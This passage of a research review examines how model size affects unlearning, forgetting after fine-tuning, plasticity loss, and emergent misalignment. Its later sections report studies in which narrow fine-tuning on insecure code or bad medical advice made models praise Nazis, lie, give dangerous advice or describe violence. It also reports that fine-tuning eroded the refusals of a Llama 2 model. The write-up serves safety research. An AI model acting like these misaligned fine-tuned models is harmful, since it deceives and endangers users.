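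Krishnan and colleagues also trained the models on some biographies ten times as often as others. After unlearning, the 20-million-parameter model's accuracy on the questions fell below 20 percent for both groups, but it kept about 20 points more accuracy in completing the frequent biographies than the rare ones. Frequent facts were also harder to remove from OLMo-7B, a much larger model trained on real text. Even when OLMo stopped naming a well-known capital, it could still classify proposed answers as true or false almost perfectly. If larger models learn more from each exposure to a fact, their facts might be harder to remove, like facts that a smaller model has seen many times.

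In *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) tried to make models forget famous people such as Stephen King. Their method, PURGE, has a model write several answers to each question. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it avoids a list of 50 names and terms associated with the person, and 0 if it doesn't. Training then makes the above-average answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. They applied PURGE to versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. After training, the larger models revealed more about the people than the smaller ones did on all three tests of forgetting, while general abilities stayed about the same at every size.

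Zaradoukas and colleagues conclude that unwanted information is harder to remove from larger models. But they compare scores after unlearning, and a 3-billion-parameter model could probably answer more questions about Stephen King to begin with. The method's effect is also modest, lowering accuracy on direct questions about the targets from 52 to 42 percent in their main experiment, on a 3.8-billion-parameter model. If the largest Qwen model started out more than ten points ahead of the smallest, that alone could produce the trend.

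*Before Forgetting, Learn to Remember* (Kwon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does report accuracy before unlearning, for two vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The researchers taught the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaVA-1.5 details about 20 invented people, then applied five methods to make the models forget a fifth of what they had learned. Before unlearning, the smaller model gave the right details 91.5 percent of the time and the larger one 96.4 percent. The table shows accuracy after unlearning on questions that name the person. The last two columns divide the percentage points lost on the people the models should remember by those lost on the people they should forget, both measured from the overall starting accuracies.

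| Method | People to forget, 7B / 13B | People to keep, 7B / 13B | Points lost per point forgotten, 7B | Same, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 27% / 40% | 57% / 68% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Gradient ascent with a penalty on changed outputs | 27% / 40% | 57% / 68% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Gradient difference | 29% / 41% | 75% / 78% | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Training to prefer refusals | 42% / 45% | 71% / 65% | 0.41 | 0.61 |
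| NPO | 22% / 36% | 50% / 63% | 0.59 | 0.55 |

The larger model forgot less with every method and, with four of the five, kept more of what it should have kept. Kwon and colleagues suggest this is because larger models store information more redundantly. However, both models were trained with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data, and these settings may just change a larger model less. The last two columns support this simpler explanation. Per point forgotten, the larger model lost slightly less of what it should have kept with three methods and more with two, so the choice of method mattered more than size.

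### Larger models start out knowing more

Models of different sizes learn different amounts from the same training data. Di Gennaro and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on the TOFU benchmark's questions and answers about invented authors. They measured how closely each model's answers matched the originals, using both the original questions and paraphrased ones. The score on the original questions grew roughly as $N^{0.27}$ and the score on the paraphrased ones as $N^{0.11}$, where $N$ is the number of parameters. The 14-fold increase in parameters from the smallest model to the largest therefore about doubled the first score and raised the second by about a third.

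This makes it unclear what "harder to forget" should mean. Suppose a small model answers 40 percent of the target questions before unlearning and 10 percent afterwards, while a large one goes from 80 percent to 20 percent. The large model looks harder to correct if we compare final scores, since its score is twice as high, but easier if we compare points lost, since it lost 60 and the small model lost 30. The two look the same if we compare the proportion lost, which is three quarters for both.

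Equal starting accuracy wouldn't fully solve the problem. A model that gives the right answer with 60 percent probability and one that gives it with 99.9 percent probability may both score as correct, but the second will probably need more unlearning before its answer changes. So the five-point gap between the two LLaVA models may understate how much better the larger one had memorized the material. The near-perfect scores on the invented biographies could also hide differences in how well the four smaller models had memorized them.

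Researchers could reduce the problem by training the small model longer, until both models assign similar probabilities to the facts. They could also compare each unlearned model with a model of the same size that never learned the facts, as Kaleem did. Neither method is perfect. Extra training, for example, may change how a small model stores information.

### Do larger models lose more of their other abilities?

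Di Gennaro and colleagues also made their four Qwen2.5 models forget a tenth of the TOFU material. They used SimNPO (a variant of NPO) and their own method, margin self-correction. Margin self-correction compares the model's score for each token of a forget-set text with its scores for the most likely alternatives, and lowers the original token's score only while it is clearly ahead. It also penalizes changes in the model's output on the retain set. Training stops when few enough original tokens in a small sample are still ahead.

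After unlearning, models of all sizes had memorized about the same amount of the forget set, even though the larger ones had memorized more beforehand. Retained utility, a combined score for performance on the retain set, rose with model size. On the fitted curves, it rose from about 0.40 to 0.60 with margin self-correction and from about 0.42 to 0.62 with SimNPO. Forgetting was similar across sizes under margin self-correction partly because the method stops every model at the same condition, but SimNPO has no such rule and gave nearly the same result.

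So the larger models ended up with higher utility, but they didn't necessarily lose less. The retain set comes from the same invented material as the forget set, and larger models had probably learned it better too, so their lead could have existed before unlearning. Settling this would require measuring how much each model's utility changed during unlearning.

The LLaVA comparison allows this subtraction for general ability. On MMBench, a broad test of understanding images, the 7-billion-parameter model lost between 0.6 and 2.6 points, depending on the method, and the 13-billion-parameter model lost between 0.3 and 0.7. With NPO, the smaller model lost 2.6 points and the larger lost 0.3. The larger model had also forgotten less, about 60 points compared with 70, but that difference seems too small to explain an eightfold gap. This is some evidence that unrelated abilities suffer less in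 a larger model, but it comes from only two models, and gradient difference lowered both models' scores by about the same amount.

### Medicine and biology at four sizes

Glarou and Jaggi provide the most useful data on how much damage comes with a given amount of forgetting. They trained models with 113, 224, 521 and 1,030 million parameters, treating medicine as the knowledge to suppress and biology as the closest subject to keep. They compared each model's loss on the correct answers to exam questions with that of an ordinary model of the same size trained on unfiltered text. A rise of 1 means the model gives each token of the correct answer, on average, about 2.7 times less probability.

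Dividing the rise in biology loss by the rise in medical loss gives the side effect per unit of intended effect:

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Filtering, then misdirection after training | Filtering plus suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| 224 million | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| 521 million | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| 1,030 million | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.14 |

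For suppression during pretraining, the ratio falls by almost half from the smallest model to the largest. Medical loss happened to rise by nearly the same amount in both models, 3.94 and 4.09, so we can compare them directly at nearly equal success. Biology loss rose by 1.01 in the smaller model and by only 0.59 in the larger one. For misdirection, the ratio falls over the first three sizes and then rises most of the way back.

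The last row needs some caution because Glarou and Jaggi changed the settings for the largest model. Each suppression step used five times the ordinary learning rate in the three smaller models but only three times in the largest. The smaller multiplier may do less damage per unit of forgetting, which could explain some of the final drop, but it can't explain the fall from 0.26 to 0.15 over the first three sizes, where the settings were the same.

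Filtering also caused some of the damage. The filter had to be broad to catch nearly all the medical documents, and more than half of what it removed wasn't medical. Filtering alone raised biology loss by 0.30 to 0.49, and the other two columns include that increase. Subtracting filtering's effect from both losses leaves the effect of the added treatment. The ratio for suppression then falls even more steeply as size increases, from 0.20 to 0.15, 0.09 and 0.05. For misdirection it is 0.22, 0.20, 0.16 and 0.20, which still shows no clear trend.

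The misdirection figures are also harder to interpret because Glarou and Jaggi tuned that method separately for each model size. Among settings with similar general performance, they chose the one that made medical knowledge hardest to restore. Settings chosen to spare biology might have produced a different pattern. They also trained each model only once, and the ratio for filtering alone varies between 0.24 and 0.35 with no consistent trend, which suggests that small differences in the table mean little.

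The improvement also doesn't extend to more distant subjects. On exam questions in subjects such as other sciences and the humanities, suppression changed the loss by +0.10, −0.05, +0.17 and +0.16, in order from the smallest model to the largest. These changes are tiny next to the rise of about 4 in medical loss, but they don't shrink with model size. The LLaVA results suggest the reverse pattern, with the larger model having the advantage on general ability but not on closely related material.

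Glarou and Jaggi offer a possible explanation for the pattern in biology. Early in training, a network may use many of the same features for medicine and biology, so suppressing one also harms the other. Larger models may separate the two subjects sooner. Consistent with this, suppressing medicine from the start of training did less harm to biology than starting 60 percent of the way through, and the gap was wider at 521 million parameters (0.70 compared with 1.02) than at 113 million (1.01 compared with 1.18). But they didn't examine the models' internal features, so the explanation is still a guess. Experiments that vary entanglement at a fixed model size, like the one by Wybitul and colleagues, test the idea more directly.

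Technical choices can also matter far more than size. Training algorithms keep running averages of past gradients, and Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for ordinary training and for suppression. When they used one set of averages for both in a 113-million-parameter model, loss on biology papers rose by 25.6 instead of 0.57. Loss on medical papers rose by 11 instead of 0.47, but most of the extra medical loss disappeared within a few steps of retraining.

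### How long the forgetting lasts

To test how durable the forgetting was, Glarou and Jaggi measured relearning cost, the amount of medical text a model needs in further training before it predicts such text as well as the unfiltered model does:

| Parameters | Filtering alone | Misdirection after training | Suppression during pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.17 million | 0.39 million |
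| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.17 million | 0.47 million |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 0.16 million | 1.58 million |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 million | 0.15 million | 2.09 million |

In the two largest models, misdirection raised the medical loss on exam questions more than suppression did, but undoing it took at most about a tenth as much text. The amount of text needed for relearning after misdirection hardly changed with model size and stayed at 1.3 to 1.5 times the amount needed after filtering alone. Unlearning a finished model wasn't very durable at any size, and there is no sign here that it becomes much less durable as models grow.

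Undoing suppression applied during pretraining took about five times as much training in the largest model as in the smallest. But the larger models had also originally trained on more text, at about 20 tokens per parameter. Relearning took about 0.017 percent of the original amount of training for the smallest model and 0.010 percent for the largest.

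## Do larger models forget more when they are fine-tuned?

Larger models usually forget less when developers fine-tune small and large models on the same amount of new text. Researchers at Apple found this for all 12 kinds of text they tried, with models of up to 1.27 billion parameters. But a study of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters found that larger models forgot more, perhaps because it used the same settings for every size. Very long pretraining (the original training on general text) can also make a model easier to damage. Mixing a little of the original text into the new data is often a cheaper way to reduce forgetting than using a larger model.

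### A law for forgetting

Forgetting here means the rise in a model's pretraining loss after fine-tuning. This loss measures how badly the model predicts unseen text of the kind it was first trained on, so it is a rough measure of general knowledge.

In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025) measured forgetting in five models with 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters. They trained each model on web text, then fine-tuned it separately on each of 12 other collections, such as emails, court documents or computer code. They used five amounts of new text, from 300,000 to 30 million tokens, and mixed in five shares of pretraining text, from none to 5 percent, for a total of 1,500 runs. In each run, they measured forgetting at the point where the model was best at predicting unseen text from the new collection.

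The rise in loss followed this formula:

$$\Delta L = A\,\frac{D^{\beta}}{\big((1 + Bp)\,N\big)^{\alpha}} + E$$

$N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of tokens of new text, and $p$ is the share of pretraining text in the mixture (0.01 for 1 percent). The other letters are constants that differ between collections. $\alpha$ sets how quickly forgetting falls as models grow, $\beta$ how quickly it rises with more new text, $B$ how much the mixed-in pretraining text helps, and $A$ the overall scale. $E$ is a small rise that would remain even in a huge model with very little new text. Bethune and colleagues attribute it to the learning rate, the size of the training steps. Pretraining ends with very small steps, and returning to larger ones undoes some of their benefit, even if the model sees only pretraining text.

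For scientific papers from arXiv, a preprint server, $A$ is 1,523, $\alpha$ is 0.74, $\beta$ is 0.30 and $B$ is 544. With 30 million tokens of new text, $D^{\beta}$ is about 175, so the top of the fraction comes to about 267,000. For a model with 109 million parameters, $N^{\alpha}$ is about 887,000, which gives a predicted rise of 0.30. The formula gives these values for all five models, leaving out the constant $E$ of 0.06:

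| Parameters | No pretraining text | 1% pretraining text |
|---|---|---|
| 41 million | 0.62 | 0.16 |
| 109 million | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| 334 million | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 665 million | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| 1.27 billion | 0.05 | 0.01 |

A rise of 0.30 means the model gives each correct token, on average, about 26 percent less probability than before, and a rise of 0.05 means about 5 percent less. These predictions are approximate because the constants are rounded. Rounding $\alpha$ to two decimals could alone shift them by about 10 percent.

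Larger models forget less in every collection, but the size of the effect varies. $\alpha$ ranges from 0.32 to 0.81, so a model with ten times as many parameters forgets two to six times less.

The law is less informative about small differences between large models. Its average error is 0.49 percent of the total pretraining loss. If that loss is around 3, the error is about 0.015, which is much smaller than 0.30 but larger than the 0.01 in the table's last row.

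Bethune and colleagues also fine-tuned the two largest models with a learning rate about a third of the others', and smaller steps tend to cause less forgetting. The lower rate probably doesn't explain the whole trend. When they fitted the law using only the three smaller models, which shared a learning rate, it predicted the larger models' pretraining loss after fine-tuning to within 0.83 percent on average.

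### Are large models just underfed?

In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) trained models from the Pythia family on 40 million tokens of Korean and measured how much their loss on English and code rose. It rose by 1.45 in a model with 160 million parameters and by 0.10 in one with 12 billion. But the smaller model had received about 70 times as much Korean per parameter, and Han, Song and Park think the largest models forgot so little because they received less new text per parameter. In longer runs, forgetting in the 12-billion-parameter model rose from 0.044 after 40 million tokens to 0.076 after 160 million.

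Apple's law suggests this is only part of the explanation. In all 12 collections, $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, so predicted forgetting falls with model size even if the amount of new text grows in proportion. In the arXiv case, a model with 1.27 billion parameters and 30 million tokens would forget about a third as much as one with 109 million parameters and 2.6 million tokens. But nobody has fitted the same law to models as large as the biggest Pythia, so the balance between model size and the amount of new text could be different there.

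Han and colleagues also traced much of the forgetting to how Adam, the standard training algorithm, scales its updates. At every position in the text, training raises the score of the correct next token and lowers the scores of all the others. The score of an English token that never occurs in the Korean text is therefore only ever lowered. The gradients that lower it are tiny, because the model already gives that token a low probability, but they all point in much the same direction. Adam divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size, so a tiny but consistent gradient moves a weight about as far as a large one.

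To test this, Han and colleagues froze the weights with the smallest gradients in the final matrix, which produces the scores. This removed 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting in five of six models, without making them worse at learning Korean. In the sixth and smallest model, freezing failed at the usual learning rate, at which training had wrecked the model, but worked at a lower one. Changing one setting of the Adam optimizer for this matrix also removed 39 to 68 percent of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion parameters. So a good deal of the forgetting here didn't come from Korean and English competing for the same parts of the network. This remedy helps mainly when the new text leaves out much of the old vocabulary. When the models learned from English instructions, most of the forgetting arose elsewhere.

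### Mixing in old text

In Apple's formula, mixing in pretraining text has the same effect on forgetting as multiplying the number of parameters by $1 + Bp$. For arXiv, a 1 percent share gives a factor of 6.4. Across the 12 collections, the factor ranges from 3.6 for court documents to 92 for mathematics problems, which are very unlike ordinary web text. The models learned the new material about equally well with or without the added text. In one run, the 1 percent was only about 600,000 tokens.

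Developers who fine-tune someone else's model often don't have its pretraining data. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, had models generate replacement text from only a beginning-of-document marker. They then penalized changes in the model's predictions on this text during fine-tuning. This penalty is the second term of the general objective for corrections, with ordinary text as the set of inputs to protect. The generated text worked about as well as real pretraining data and nearly eliminated forgetting in a 205-million-parameter model. It also worked in a one-billion-parameter version of Llama that was learning Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

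### Damage that an average hides

A small rise in average loss can hide serious damage to a particular behavior. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen model with 80 billion parameters on legal data. Its scores on a broad knowledge exam and an instruction-following test each rose by less than 1 percent, but its score for working across languages fell by 16.4 percent. Across seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, all trained with the same settings, they found no consistent relationship between size and forgetting.

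Refusals of harmful requests can also disappear. In *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, Kalajdzievski (2024) found that a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model refused 32 of 50 harmful instructions. It refused 24 after fine-tuning on recent news articles, and only 16 when fine-tuned instead on a general set of instructions and answers. The accuracy of the model fine-tuned on instructions fell only from 54.1 to 52.0 percent on a set of science questions, but it gave a different answer to about a third of them, with gains on some questions offsetting losses on others. Average loss may likewise fail to reveal a change in a model's character after narrow training.

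### Does better learning cause more forgetting?

Kalajdzievski also proposed an early explanation for why larger models might forget more, which an earlier study had reported. Forgetting rose in a straight line as the loss on the new data fell:

$$L_f = s - c\,L_{ft}$$

$L_{ft}$ is the loss on the new data, $s$ and $c$ are constants, and $L_f$ measures forgetting by how badly the fine-tuned model predicts the original model's choices of next token. On the instruction data, $c$ was 1.73, so $L_f$ rose by about 0.17 for each drop of 0.1 in $L_{ft}$. Kalajdzievski concluded that larger models forget more mainly because they fit the new data better.

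However, Kalajdzievski used only one base model and varied how many parameters fine-tuning could change. The experiment used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices that are added to them. Larger matrices have more trainable parameters, but the base model stays the same size, so the experiment didn't test the conclusion about larger models. Apple's results contradict that conclusion, because its larger models reached a lower loss on the new data and also forgot less.

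Later work also shows that models can learn a task equally well but forget different amounts. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, fine-tuned four models with one billion parameters each, using several learning rates. Among runs that reached the same fine-tuning loss, those with higher learning rates had lost more general ability, and their internal activity had drifted further from that of the original model. Comparisons between equally successful models therefore still depend on how developers trained them.

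### An experiment with the opposite trend

The learning rate may also explain the clearest case of larger models forgetting more. Riemer, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Approximate Regularized Replay for Efficient Supervised Fine-Tuning*, used LoRA to fine-tune four Qwen2.5 models on five writing tasks, such as simplifying text or composing headlines. Each task had only 1,000 training examples. They then averaged the models' scores on six general benchmarks:

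| Parameters | Average score before | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 48.1 | 9.3 | 19% |
| 3 billion | 58.4 | 14.4 | 25% |
| 7 billion | 66.2 | 17.1 | 26% |
| 14 billion | 68.3 | 20.9 | 31% |

After fine-tuning, the largest model scored slightly lower than the smallest model had before fine-tuning. Larger models started with higher scores, but they also lost a larger share of them. They learned the new tasks slightly better too. The model with 14 billion parameters gained 2.9 points on those tasks, and the one with 1.5 billion gained 2.3. That difference seems far too small to explain why the larger model lost more than twice as many points as the smaller one.

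Riemer and colleagues chose the learning rate in trials with the 3-billion-parameter model and used it for every size, so it may have been too high for the larger ones. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026), the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model also forgot a great deal under some settings, but other settings produced similar gains on the new task with little or no forgetting. Most of the forgetting in that study appeared on tests that require a model to write out an answer, as do two of Riemer and colleagues' six benchmarks. Part of the drop on their benchmarks may therefore come from models answering less often in the required form, which would hardly affect average loss on web text.

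The trend also disappeared when Riemer and colleagues protected the models strongly enough. They added one passage of public web text for every training example and penalized changes in the output. With a fairly strong penalty, none of the four models lost more than half a point, though they gained an average of only 1.5 points on the new tasks, compared with 2.5 without protection. A weaker penalty preserved the full gain, but the largest model then lost 5.3 points and the smallest 1.3. Because they did not tune the learning rate for each model, it is hard to tell how much of that difference comes from size itself.

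### Longer pretraining makes models more fragile

Developers often train small models, which are cheap to run, on far more text than would give the best result for the amount of computing used in training. The extra text improves the model but can make it perform worse after fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the one trained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned to follow instructions, the 3-trillion-token version was worse by up to 3 percent on a test of following instructions and about 2 percent on a set of science questions.

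A seven-billion-parameter OLMo model showed no such decline up to 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may be less prone to this decline, or this one may not have been trained on enough tokens for it to appear. It was trained on only about 430 tokens per parameter, while the smaller model's decline began at around 2,500.

To find the cause, Springer and colleagues trained models with 15 to 90 million parameters on up to 128 billion tokens and added the same amount of random noise to the weights at different stages of training. The longer a model had trained, the more the noise hurt its predictions. This resembles Fisher's model, in which a random mutation of a given size is more likely to do harm when the organism is close to its optimum.

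They also worked out the effect in a simple two-layer linear network, which learns features one at a time, from strongest to weakest. If each layer is $d$ units wide and the noise in each weight has variance $\gamma^2$, learning a feature of strength $\sigma$ changes the noisy network's loss by at least

$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma)\,\sigma$$

Learning the feature improves the network's predictions, which lowers the loss by $\sigma^2$, but it also gives the noise something new to disrupt, which raises the loss by $2d\gamma^2\sigma$. Strong features are worth learning despite the noise, but once the remaining ones are weaker than $2d\gamma^2$, further training makes the noisy network worse. Each feature is a little like another trait in Fisher's organism, because it is one more thing a random change can spoil.

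Marek and colleagues attribute the problem to limited capacity. Language models seem able to store about 2 to 4 bits of information per parameter, so a small model that has been trained for a very long time may have to overwrite old information to learn anything new. They trained a model with 6 million parameters on English and Spanish and then fine-tuned it on Spanish. After pretraining on 20 tokens per parameter, the model could improve its Spanish without getting worse at English, as long as they penalized changes in its earlier predictions. After 17,000 tokens per parameter, it could improve in one language only by getting worse in the other.

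They also compared models of different sizes that had reached the same pretraining loss, and the larger ones forgot less. But larger models need less text to reach a given loss, so they had also been trained for less time. Mixing in old data reduced forgetting much more than increasing model size did. Most of the models had 46 million parameters or fewer, so the experiments show how limited capacity could cause forgetting, but not how often it does in models that people use.

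Rofin and colleagues offer a different explanation. Developers usually lower the learning rate toward the end of pretraining, which leaves the model at a point where the loss curves more sharply, so a step of the same size during fine-tuning does more damage. If they are right, part of the fragility comes from the training schedule, and developers could reduce it without a larger model. Marek and colleagues found less forgetting when the learning rate was high in pretraining and low in fine-tuning, which is compatible with this explanation.

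### Losing the ability to learn

Long training can also make a network slower to learn anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This differs from forgetting because the old abilities may be intact. It would make corrections take more effort rather than give them wider side effects.

*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) studied plasticity loss in models with 5 to 314 million parameters, not counting the vectors that represent tokens. The models learned eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and then started again with fresh text. After each round, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a ninth language, and measured how quickly its loss fell. They then discarded the copy so that Vietnamese stayed new to the original model.

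At first, knowing other languages helped most of the models learn Vietnamese faster. Later they all became slower. The two smallest got worse immediately after the first round, while a model with 83 million parameters kept improving until the seventh. The turning point followed

$$T = 1.3 \times 10^{-5}\, P^{0.83}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters and $T$ is the number of 5-billion-token blocks of training. Ten times as many parameters therefore delay the decline by a factor of only 6.7. The formula puts the turning point at about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. That is 1,800 tokens per parameter for the smaller model and about 1,300 for the larger. If developers increase the training text in proportion to size, the larger model reaches its turning point at an earlier stage of its training.

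These two predictions fit Springer and colleagues' results for OLMo, but the one for the larger model applies the formula to a model 22 times the size of any in the experiment. The decline doesn't depend on switching between languages, since models with 5, 12 and 27 million parameters also slowed down when they trained on a steady mixture of all eight. The changes were small, however. The largest model's average loss while learning Vietnamese was, at its best, only a little over 1.5 percent lower than after the first round. Learning a language from 5 billion tokens is also a far bigger task than changing one behavior, so a model could lose some plasticity and still be easy to correct.

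## Does narrow fine-tuning change larger models more broadly?

Narrow fine-tuning sometimes changes larger models more broadly, but the evidence is inconsistent. In the largest comparison, models with more parameters became more harmful on unrelated topics after being fine-tuned to write insecure code. But most of that trend comes from four models with 200 billion parameters or more, and a later benchmark of models with 4 to 70 billion parameters found no clear relation to size. Training data and learning rate seem to matter at least as much as size. The broad change appears to come from internal features that many behaviors share, which may also be why a small amount of good training data can reverse most of it.

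### From insecure code to harmful advice

In the first demonstration of emergent misalignment, in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests and answers. The answers contained security holes that the users hadn't asked for and weren't warned about. The resulting model praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code.

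Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code, but users asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither dataset made the models broadly harmful in the original tests. The insecure code alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. The writer's apparent intentions seem to matter too.

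The second control is less clear-cut than it first appeared. When Dubiński and colleagues asked the usual test questions as if they were preparing class materials, a GPT-4.1 model trained on the educational data gave harmful answers 7.1 percent of the time, while GPT-4o almost never did.

The size of the effect also depends on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original GPT-4o model gave harmful answers 20 percent of the time on eight questions the researchers selected, but 6 percent of the time on 48 questions they fixed in advance.

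### The same experiment in 13 models

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models from four families, with 4 to 671 billion parameters. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code. Each copy then completed 240 sentences three times. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". A DeepSeek model trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described confronting the person with a gun.

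Another AI model scored each completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is the most benign. The table shows how far the insecure copy scored below the secure one. This difference excludes any harm caused by fine-tuning on code in general. The two runs used different random seeds, and an asterisk marks a statistically significant increase in harm.

| Model | Parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06* | 4.42* |
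| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 billion | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 billion | 0.33 | −0.37 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 | 1.00* |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 billion | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 billion | −1.46 | −0.48 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 billion | 0.07 | no data |
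| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 billion | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 billion | −0.28 | 0.28 |

Only two of the 12 open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more harmful in both runs. GPT-4o had a difference of 2.38. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size, but Schreiber and Goldstein put it at 200 billion parameters. Across all 13 models, the correlation between size and harm was 0.67.

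They then trained the 12 open models on reckless medical advice. This time all 12 became significantly more harmful, including the one with 4 billion parameters, and the correlation with size rose to 0.90. The medical results therefore support a trend with size, but not a minimum size below which models are unaffected. Some of this harm was close to what the training taught, since several test sentences concern human safety. Truthfulness is arguably further from what the training taught, and there the correlation with size was 0.72.

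### How solid is the trend with size?

The insecure-code trend depends on the four models with 200 billion parameters or more, two of which are versions of the same DeepSeek network. Among the nine smaller models, the correlation in the published scores is only about 0.3, which could easily be chance. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the largest models drive the result and that differences between model families could explain part of it.

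The ranking by size is also debatable. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses about 37 billion and Qwen3-235B about 22 billion. If we ranked models by the parameters they use per token, both would fall below the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, which use all of theirs. The total may still be the better measure of how much a model can store, but with so few large models, the choice of measure makes a big difference.

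Learning rates also varied, because Schreiber and Goldstein set each model's rate by standard rules of thumb. In GPT-4o, cutting the learning rate to 3 percent of the default reduced the difference from 2.38 to 0.56, while the model kept 97.7 percent of its performance on the task. That would move GPT-4o from near the top of the ranking to the middle, below Qwen3-30B-Base, whose two runs average 0.67.

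Comparing models within one family avoids some of these problems. Schreiber and Goldstein cite an experiment by Chua and colleagues, who trained Qwen3 models on bad medical advice. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on each of 13 datasets, using the same settings throughout. They tested for eight kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and discrimination, and left out questions on the training topic. Their score is how much behavior worsened as a share of how much it could have, from 0 for no change to 1 for the worst possible result.

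| Source | Family | Training data | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Qwen3 | Insecure code | 4B: 0.0 points | 235B: 1.1 points |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Llama 3.1, base | Insecure code | 8B: 0.1 points | 70B: 1.5 points |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Llama 3.1 and 3.3, instruct | Insecure code | 8B: 0.2 points | 70B: 0.0 points |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | GPT-OSS | Insecure code | 20B: −1.0 points | 120B: 0.2 points |
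| Chua and colleagues | Qwen3 | Medical advice | 8B: 0–9% of answers | 32B: about 42% |
| Domingues and colleagues | Qwen3 | 13 datasets | 8B: score of 0.24 | 32B: score of 0.20 |
| Domingues and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 13 datasets | 4B: score of 0.22 | 12B: score of 0.22 |

The larger model fared worse in four of the seven pairs, though neither GPT-OSS model showed a significant effect. The last two pairs suggest the trend may disappear when researchers average over many datasets and use the same settings for every size. But a fixed learning rate may simply change a larger model less.

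Differences between models of similar size were much larger in this benchmark. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.565, while Qwen3.8-27B scored 0.001. Some of Ministral's score may reflect confusion, because its general ability also fell by almost 7 percentage points. The Qwen model may have changed so little because the fine-tuning method, LoRA, was applied to only part of its unusual architecture.

In 2025, Craig Dickson tested models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found the opposite trend, with larger models tending to be less misaligned. The correlation was −0.63, but it wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.07), and misalignment rates were low at every size. Schreiber and Goldstein consider this compatible with a threshold near 200 billion parameters. Neither Dickson nor Domingues and colleagues tested any model that large.

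But a general threshold at that size seems unlikely. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice raised its share of harmful answers from 0 to 40.7 percent. Training the same model on insecure code had no consistent effect in Schreiber and Goldstein's two runs. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model was one of the two most affected in the original experiments. If there is a threshold, it probably applies to insecure code and similarly weak triggers.

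Most of these studies also measure how harmful a model becomes on unrelated questions, which differs from how many of its behaviors change. Domingues and colleagues found that pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the original eight questions often differed in which behaviors had worsened. In 68 percent of these pairs, at least one behavior differed by more than 0.20 on their scale. The results for their two Qwen3 models don't suggest that changes become broader with size, since the larger model scored lower on five of the eight behaviors and slightly higher on the other three.

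### Stopping before the damage spreads

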